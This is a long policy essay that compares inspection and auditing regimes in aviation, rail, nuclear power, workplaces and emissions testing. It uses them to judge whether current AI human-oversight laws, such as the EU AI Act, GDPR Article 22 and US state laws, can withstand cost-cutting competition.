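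New airlines also needed certification before they could fly. The FAA admitted that routine inspections were "mostly left undone" while its staff certified them. It changed its approach in 1984 with a series of major audits, which led to large fines for well-known airlines.

Savage considers FAA surveillance between 1978 and 1984 clearly inadequate, yet finds nothing unusual in the accident data for those years. This makes it harder to credit inspectors with the airlines' good safety record. Airlines may have kept their safeguards for their own reasons, or they may have benefited from earlier maintenance and training. Savage doubts that anyone will ever know how close the country came to a rise in accidents.

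The FAA failed differently with ValuJet, because its staff had seen the danger. The airline grew from two planes in 1993 to about 50 in 1996. In February 1996, an internal FAA memo suggested making ValuJet requalify for its license immediately. The FAA increased its inspections but let the airline keep flying, and it did not stop until June, five weeks after the Miami crash.

At the time, the FAA was legally required to promote aviation as well as police it. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, argued that this had made the agency too friendly with airlines, and Congress removed the duty to promote aviation after the crash. The General Accounting Office had been criticizing the FAA's inspections for years, in 31 reports between 1985 and 1996 by Savage's count.

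### Checks on the road and on the track

Before 1986, a truck driver could hold licenses from several states and keep driving on one after losing another. Congress replaced these with a single commercial license and a uniform test. According to Savage, the trucking laws of 1982 to 1986 also funded more audits of trucking companies and semi-random roadside checks.

A roadside check has two advantages over an audit followed by a fine. The inspector looks at the truck itself, and so can find bad brakes even when the company's records look fine. The inspector can also keep an unsafe truck off the road until it is repaired, so even a company that can't pay a fine loses that day's delivery.

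The rate of fatal truck crashes then fell faster than the rate for all vehicles. But these laws applied to the whole country, so researchers have no comparable group of truckers who were not subject to them.

Railroads came under federal track standards after tank cars ruptured in several accidents in 1969. The Federal Railroad Administration sorted track into six classes, each with its own engineering requirements and maximum speed. A railroad with bad track could repair it or lose money by running its trains more slowly.

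Even so, the rate of accidents caused by track defects rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978. Standards alone were not enough while railroads were short of money and inspectors covered little of the track. By the early 2000s, the rate had fallen to a quarter of its 1978 peak.

The timing slightly favors the inspectors in the dispute described earlier over who deserved credit for the fall in accidents. They began covering much more track after 1978, when the accident rate started to fall, while railroads' capital spending on track rose strongly only from 1982. But the decline in yard work would have reduced accidents anyway.

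Inspections and spending rose together for years afterward, so statistics can't separate their effects. If both doubled while accidents fell by 60%, for example, a model based only on inspections would fit the data as well as one based only on spending. To tell them apart, researchers would need profitable railroads that inspectors rarely visited, or poor ones that they visited often. Perhaps neither inspections nor money works well alone, since a railroad with no money can't obey an order to repair its track, and a rich one may prefer to pay its shareholders.

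### Nuclear inspectors, rivals and insurers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and the NRC moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

Inspectors stationed at a plant full time can still miss a problem, and their agency can fail to act on one it suspects. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The damage had grown for years while NRC inspectors worked on site. The NRC had already suspected cracks at the plant but let it postpone the shutdown needed to check for them. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner the cost.

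Nuclear companies also inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts to each plant about every two years and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of rival companies, so executives whose plants score poorly are embarrassed in front of their peers.

INPO can also turn to the government. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that it twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

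Nuclear companies have financial reasons to care about one another's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law makes the owners of all the other reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. A company with five reactors could owe $800 million for a rival's accident. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also requires membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and uses INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a company that cuts a safeguard may pay more for insurance even if no accident follows.

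INPO started under favorable conditions. It had few members, and most could pass the cost of improvements on to customers because state governments set their prices. King and Lenox suggest that this lack of competition helped it succeed. The safety record held up after many reactors entered the competitive market, so the system seems to have survived competition. But no study has separated INPO's contribution from that of the NRC or the insurers.

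British nuclear inspectors prepared for competition better than the FAA did. According to the study by Bier and colleagues for the NRC, they expected privatization to bring more work and hired some extra staff beforehand. They and the American railroad regulator also came to require advance approval for major changes that could harm safety, such as large staff cuts or mergers. The company can choose its own method, but it has to show that its plan is adequate before it can make the change and start saving money.

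### Finding out what went wrong

Crash investigators make carelessness more expensive for airlines by showing who was responsible. Without them, insurers and investors could not tell whether an airline had caused a crash or been unlucky.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can blame the regulator, as it did after the ValuJet crash. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to treat its investigations like trials.

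However, the NTSB can only recommend changes. After a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet in 1988, it asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in that type of hold. The FAA declined because of the cost. It adopted the requirement in 1998, two years after the same kind of hold caught fire on the ValuJet flight.

A good reporting system can reveal a danger before people are hurt, whereas an investigation usually begins afterward. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

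The FAA set up a national reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses. NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

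Protected reporting makes it harder for a company to hide the effects of cutting safeguards, because employees can reveal them at little risk to themselves. Railroad managers whose bonuses depended on low injury counts had an incentive to keep injuries from being reported. But nobody knows how many accidents aviation's reporting system has prevented. Pilots choose what to report, so a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that pilots trust the system more.

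### The effect of a surprise inspection

Better evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, where researchers could compare inspected and uninspected firms. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) covers firms in dangerous industries in California between 1996 and 2006. It matches 409 firms that the state's workplace safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 uninspected firms in the same industries and regions, and compares how injuries changed in each group.

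After inspections, firms had 9.5% fewer injuries than expected without them, and the cost of workers' injury claims fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or credit ratings, or drove firms out of business. A U.S. Department of Labor review rates the evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency chose firms at random, but the researchers had no list of eligible firms and had to find their own comparison group.

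The same researchers later ran a larger test of a federal program that did use a proper lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the test covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, and the estimated reduction at workplaces that inspectors actually visited was 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

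Even a small percentage reduction in injuries can be valuable. Each inspection prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries and cost the government about $3,400, or $4,250 per injury prevented. These costs exclude what employers spent on improvements.

Both studies probably understate the value of random inspection, because they measure only the effect of a visit. If the chance of a visit makes every firm more careful, uninspected firms become safer too, and comparing them with inspected firms misses that benefit.

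It is less clear that these inspections stopped firms from neglecting safety when doing so was profitable. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, many firms had been losing money by neglecting hazards, perhaps because managers hadn't noticed them. An inspector can correct that mistake with advice and a modest fine, but a firm that profits from neglect needs a stronger reason to change.

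### Inspectors who depend on the firms they inspect

In many industries, the firm under inspection hires the inspector. This gives the inspector a reason to be lenient, which competition among inspectors can strengthen.

In the car emissions tests described earlier, garages with more competitors passed more cars even though New York State fixes the price of a test at about $11 or $27, depending on the area. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. Losing a customer can cost a garage over $2,000 a year in repair work, far more than the price of the test.

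Each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile led garages to pass about one more car in every 100 that should have failed. New garages responded most strongly. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. This makes it more likely that competition caused the leniency at other garages. Pierce and Snyder found, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, that when New York tightened its limits in an earlier test, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which repairs could hardly explain.

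One extra competitor has a small effect in New York, but the first competitor in a market may have a much larger one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) analyzes more than 15 million vehicle inspections in Chile, where about half of the local markets had only one inspection company. When the government let in another company, the existing company's pass rate for the combined safety and emissions inspection rose by almost 10 percentage points. Its pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so it rejected about half as many polluting cars. The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and nearby air pollution rose by about 20%.

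Barahona and colleagues conclude that one company should run all the vehicle inspections in each area. Companies would still bid for the contract, but drivers couldn't leave the winner for a more lenient company. If a government wants several companies, it could assign each driver to one of them and tax drivers who switch.

Price competition made matters worse in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying an average of 24,000, so an honest auditor would lose money. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues conclude in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a factory below the legal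 limit, often just below it.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They left half under the old rules and changed four things for the rest.

- A random draw assigned each factory its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
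- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

False reports that a factory had met a limit fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing better auditors. The factories also polluted less. The dirtiest ones cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

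The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecking does little if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor, random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, and a higher fee alone may just increase a dishonest auditor's profit. The regulator could also close factories, so the experiment didn't test how well good auditors work under a weak government.

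A 2002 US accounting reform law created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the companies still choose and pay those auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the board's experience to argue that AI companies shouldn't pick their own auditors, and suggests that a regulator choose them or a central fund pay them.

### A voluntary code for chemical companies

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code included over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King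 and Lenox studied the code, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow it.

A voluntary industry code can attract the companies that most need a better image. King and Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program polluted more than similar companies when the program began. Emissions then fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than nonmembers. In some analyses members improved more slowly, though that gap disappeared when King and Lenox accounted for permanent differences between companies.

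In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized the earlier study for not properly accounting for which companies chose to join. They used a different method on 2,735 plants and still found that membership didn't reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of their analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%.

But the code may have improved safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. One plausible reason is that companies already want to avoid explosions, which destroy their own equipment and stop production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. Advice from other members would therefore do more to prevent explosions than to reduce pollution, since polluting saves a company money.

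The association later added outside inspections and a way to discipline members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that these changes seem to have helped and that the earlier research with Lenox had encouraged them. However, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* that mandatory outside certification from 2005 had no significant effect on accidents. Certification may have added little if members were already trying to avoid accidents. Its effect may also depend on who pays the certifier.

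### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA has too few experts to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, the engineers who did this work once reported directly to the FAA. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, they reported to Boeing managers instead, so an engineer who raised a problem could delay a project for the managers who decided on promotions.

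The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it did so in both fatal crashes. The House committee that investigated reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay the pilot judged would be catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but didn't tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure in this role.

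Manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. The FAA's own staff may know less about a new design than the manufacturer's employees do. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so returning the work to the FAA might not have been enough. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people who do the work, and banned managers from interfering with them.

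### What the successful structures had in common

| Structure | How it changed the incentive to cut | Strength of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for small and large airlines | Rivals could no longer save money by following looser rules | Weak, since aircraft also improved | Commuter flying became much safer |
| FAA inspection, 1978–84 | Airlines had less chance of getting caught | Weak | No visible rise in accidents |
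| Truck licenses and roadside checks | An unsafe truck or driver stopped earning money | Weak, with no comparison group | Fatal crash rates fell faster than for all vehicles |
| Track standards and inspection | Bad track meant fines and slower trains | Moderate, but inseparable from higher profits | Track accidents fell by three-quarters |
| Nuclear inspectors, INPO and shared insurance | Rivals and insurers had reasons to object to cuts | Moderate for the whole system, weak for each part | Safety held steady or improved under competition |
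| Accident investigation and protected reporting | Carelessness was harder to hide | Individual cases | Regulators fixed some hazards, sometimes late |
| Random workplace inspection | Any firm could get a visit | Good | Injuries fell by about 3–10% |
| Auditors with pay from a central fund | Auditors gained nothing by being lenient | Strong, from a randomized experiment | False reports fell by 80%, and pollution fell |
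| Competing emissions-test companies | Strict companies lost customers | Good | Too many cars passed |
| Responsible Care before outside checks | Members faced no penalty for ignoring the code | Good on pollution, limited on accidents | No cut in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| Certification by Boeing employees | Strict engineers risked trouble with their employer | Individual case | The FAA missed a fatal danger |

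The successful structures didn't all work in the same way, but together they suggest six features to look for:

- Every competitor has to meet the same minimum.
- Inspectors don't lose pay or customers when they report a problem.
- Someone independent rechecks a random part of the work.
- The regulator can quickly stop a firm from operating, and is willing to do it.
- The number of inspectors keeps up with the number of firms and the amount of work.
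- People outside the firm learn about its failures, including near misses.

The evidence is strongest for independent inspectors and random rechecks, because the Gujarat experiment tested them together. Evidence from Chile indicates that independence also depends on whether an unhappy customer can switch to another company, since drivers there paid the inspection company even where it had a monopoly.

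Requiring the same minimum safeguards of every competitor is a sensible response to price competition, but no study reviewed here isolates its effect. The case for maintaining inspector numbers is also less certain than it sounds, because airline accidents did not visibly rise during the years of poor FAA inspection. ValuJet and Davis-Besse suggest that a regulator's willingness to act matters, but they are only two cases, and both became famous because something went wrong.

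Rules need stronger enforcement when the harm from ignoring them falls mostly on people outside the firm. Workplace inspections and the chemical industry's voluntary code seem to have prevented accidents without severe penalties, probably because accidents were also expensive for the firms. The code failed on pollution, which mostly hurt other people. In Gujarat, pollution fell once a regulator that could close factories began to receive honest measurements.

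## Whether AI oversight rules share the features that worked

By December 2026 several laws required companies to have people review certain AI decisions. Most describe who the reviewer must be, but they don't limit how many cases one person may handle, and few provide for regular outside checks. The oversight duties in the most detailed law, the European Union's AI Act, will not apply until December 2027.

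### Europe's postponed duties

The AI Act, passed in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also know that people tend to trust an AI too much.

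The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. A bank could therefore have one trained employee oversee 100 loan decisions a day or 10,000. The oversight duties specify how many people are needed only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two people must verify each match, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

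These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to December 2, 2027 for most uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also relaxed a rule on staff knowledge of AI. Companies must now support their employees' training but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge.

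The high-risk rules also exempt most systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. If complying costs €2 per output, a company with a system from November 2027 could charge €2 less than a rival that launched an equally good one in January 2028. Small commuter planes once had a similar advantage over larger ones. The exemption may not last long for companies that update their AI often, but it gives others a reason to keep an old system even when a new one would make fewer errors.

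### Laws that already require a person

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

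A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all relevant data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts automatically, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

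By this standard, the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal would almost certainly not count as human involvement, though an authority would first have to find out about it.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from refusing, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may make those decisions, after considering the patient's circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws. Arizona's requires a doctor to use independent judgment and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation.

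None of these state laws sets a minimum time per case. They also leave out many patients, because most Americans with insurance through their job are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law largely prevents states from regulating.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important services.

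Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines human review unusually clearly. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision. They must also examine the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the AI's output, and not accept that output by default. However, companies have to provide this review only to people who ask for it after an unfavorable decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

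That last condition could defeat the purpose of a legal minimum. Suppose a careful review costs a lender $15, and a price war cuts its profit per application from $20 to $5. The lender could argue that the review it offered last year is no longer commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general must issue rules on human review by January 1, 2027, and could prevent this by defining the phrase narrowly.

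Governments can face competitive pressure too. Many technology companies warned that Colorado's 2024 AI law would drive businesses away from the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the decision to repeal and replace the law to wider worries about overregulation, which also motivated the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

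### Driverless cars and the most advanced models

California's rules for testing driverless cars, first issued in 2018, require remote operators to hold the right driver's license and complete training. The 2018 rules set no limit on how many cars one person could monitor.

But the state can stop a driverless car company quickly. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits. Since July 2026, California police have been able to report driverless cars' traffic violations to the state agency that issues the permits.

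The federal government has no general law requiring human review of AI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A developer that refuses can release its model up to a month sooner than rivals that take part. If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind its rivals by testing for longer.

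The framework may be less voluntary than it looks. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The government has therefore shown that it can quickly make a company withdraw a model. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats every developer alike.

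The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such an inquiry could help customers who can't see whether a company keeps its promises. But it doesn't set a minimum level of oversight for every company, because a company that never promised human review can't deceive anyone by omitting it. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, although breaking a later FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

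### Who checks the reviewers

| Rule | Does it bind every competitor? | Minimum for human oversight | Who can inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From December 2027, with an exemption for older systems | Competence, training, authority and support | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for serious decisions about people | Authority to change the decision, and a look at all relevant data | Data protection authorities |
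| California's SB 1120 | Only insurers that the state regulates | A qualified clinician decides | State insurance and health plan regulators |
| Colorado's new law | Most companies, but it exempts much of insurance and health care | Training, authority and a look at the primary evidence | The attorney general |
| California's driverless car rules | Yes, within the state | A license and training for remote operators | The Department of Motor Vehicles |
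| US voluntary framework | No | None known | The federal government |

The European Commission's AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. But it mainly supervises AI in very large online platforms and systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A bank or employer that buys its AI from another company answers to a national authority instead.

Developers of most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, assess their own compliance before selling them. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and the European Commission's *Article 43* lets the developer choose the assessor. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. Where the AI Office is responsible, the Commission assigns the work, which should give assessors less reason to be lenient, but the developer still pays the assessor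 directly. Either way, the assessor looks at the system itself and can't know how many reviewers a deployer will employ later.

California's arrangement for health plans is closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. Plans pay a levy to the state department that supervises them, so they fund their inspectors but can't choose them. SB 1120 also opens their AI tools to inspection. State insurance regulators elsewhere have been testing a tool for evaluating insurers' AI, with a national rollout planned for November 2026, according to Monitaur, which sells AI governance software.

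Colorado has given its attorney general $46,190 to start enforcing the new law, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. If an investigation took two weeks, that much staff time would cover about ten a year statewide. Existing staff could take on more, but the number of inspectors is unlikely to keep pace with the number of companies using AI.

Inspectors also need a way to tell good review from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily do this. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a training certificate and an override button, but needs an experiment to find out whether the reviewer catches errors. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record when each case opened and closed, an inspector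 could at least spot a reviewer who spends one second on each.

### Whether the fine exceeds the saving

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *S*,

where *p* is the yearly chance that the regulator catches the company, *F* is the fine and *S* is the yearly saving from dropping review. Standard Intelligence, which publishes a handbook for deployers, puts the maximum AI Act fine for breaking their duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. For a large company the higher figure applies. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower one, and the 2026 regulation extended that lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies just above medium size.

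In an example with invented figures, a mid-cap with €100 million in revenue uses AI to screen a million job applications a year. Human review costs €2 per application, so dropping it saves €2 million a year. A larger company has €10 billion in revenue and screens 20 million applications.

| Company | Yearly saving | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
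| Mid-cap before the 2026 change | €2 million | €15 million | 13% |
| Mid-cap after the change | €2 million | €3 million | 67% |
| Large company | €40 million | €300 million | 13% |

Suppose the national authority inspects 40 of 2,000 deployers a year, always notices missing review and always imposes the maximum fine. The chance of being caught is 2% a year, so the mid-cap's expected fine is €60,000 a year, far below its €2 million saving. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed €100 million, its entire yearly revenue. A real authority would probably miss some violations and impose smaller fines, so the deterrent would be even weaker.

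The comparison leaves out some costs to the company. Victims may sue, and the authority can order the company to fix the problem or stop using the system. Complaints can also lead inspectors to a violation. The AI Act lets anyone submit a complaint, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, and requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. But a rejected applicant who knows about the AI still can't see whether anyone checked its output.

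Colorado's penalties are much larger relative to the saving. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports a maximum of $20,000 per violation, and the state's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. A company that ignored 500 requests for a $50 review would save $25,000 and risk a $10 million penalty, so a 0.25% chance of paying it would cancel the gain.

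However, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. A company that restores human review in time can avoid a penalty and keep what it saved by dropping it. The attorney general can skip this grace period if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, so the deterrent depends heavily on proving what managers knew.

### Objections to mandatory review

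A law can require a human reviewer but can't easily make that person pay attention. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the reviewer's working conditions can encourage too much trust in AI.

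Regulators could test reviewers instead of just requiring companies to have them. An inspector could plant 200 known errors among a company's cases and require its reviewers to catch at least half. The company could not satisfy that rule by hiring people to approve everything. It would have to give reviewers enough time or find another way to catch the errors.

Mandatory review can also make decisions worse once the AI is accurate enough. Suppose our reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors but also wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs. Review would lower the final error rate from 2% to 1.8% for an AI that errs 2% of the time, but raise it from 0.5% to 1.2% for one that errs 0.5% of the time. In the second case, a law requiring the reviewer would more than double the number of mistakes the company has to pay for.

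The cost of complying may favor large companies. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems and attributes it to the European Commission. At the top of that range, a company that produces 10,000 outputs pays about €4 for each, while one that produces 10 million pays less than half a cent. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that postponing the high-risk deadline was mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

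This objection is stronger against paperwork than against human review. A review that costs €2 per output adds roughly the same amount to the price at a small company as at a large one. Documentation costs nearly the same however many outputs a company produces, so it costs a small company more per output. The EU's 2026 regulation lets smaller companies use simplified technical documents, which reduces their disadvantage without exempting them from oversight. Lower fines are a riskier way to help them, because small companies short of cash may already have the strongest reasons to cut safeguards.

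### Permitted error rates instead of staffing

A regulator could limit how many errors reach the public and let companies decide how to stay within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.8% of outputs. A company whose AI errs 2% of the time could comply by keeping a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and leaves correct outputs alone. A rival whose AI errs 0.5% of the time could comply without a reviewer. Companies would still compete to cut costs, but they couldn't do so by letting through more errors than the limit allows.

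In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes a similar form of oversight for an AI that sets employees' raises. People would check that the overall results stayed within a set level of parity, rather than examine each raise. A limit on errors alone would not satisfy the AI Act, since Article 14 also requires that people be able to override the system.

Someone independent would have to measure the errors. For an insurer, the regulator could pay outside doctors to recheck 2,000 randomly chosen refusals a year, which would cost $60,000 at $30 each. The insurer might still gain money from each wrongful refusal, but it would face a penalty if the doctors found too many. Doctors will sometimes disagree about what counts as an error, so the regulator would need a way to settle disputes.

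An average can also hide harm to a minority. If an AI errs in 0.4% of cases for nine-tenths of applicants and 4.4% for the rest, its overall error rate is 0.8%, exactly at the limit. The regulator would need separate limits for groups that the AI might treat worse, and larger samples to measure each group's error rate.

Error limits don't work for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an inspector would need to see about three million uses without a failure. If one failure could kill many people, regulators can't wait for failures to learn that a system is unsafe. For irreversible actions, a rule that requires a person's approval or an independently tested automatic limit is easier to enforce before any harm happens.
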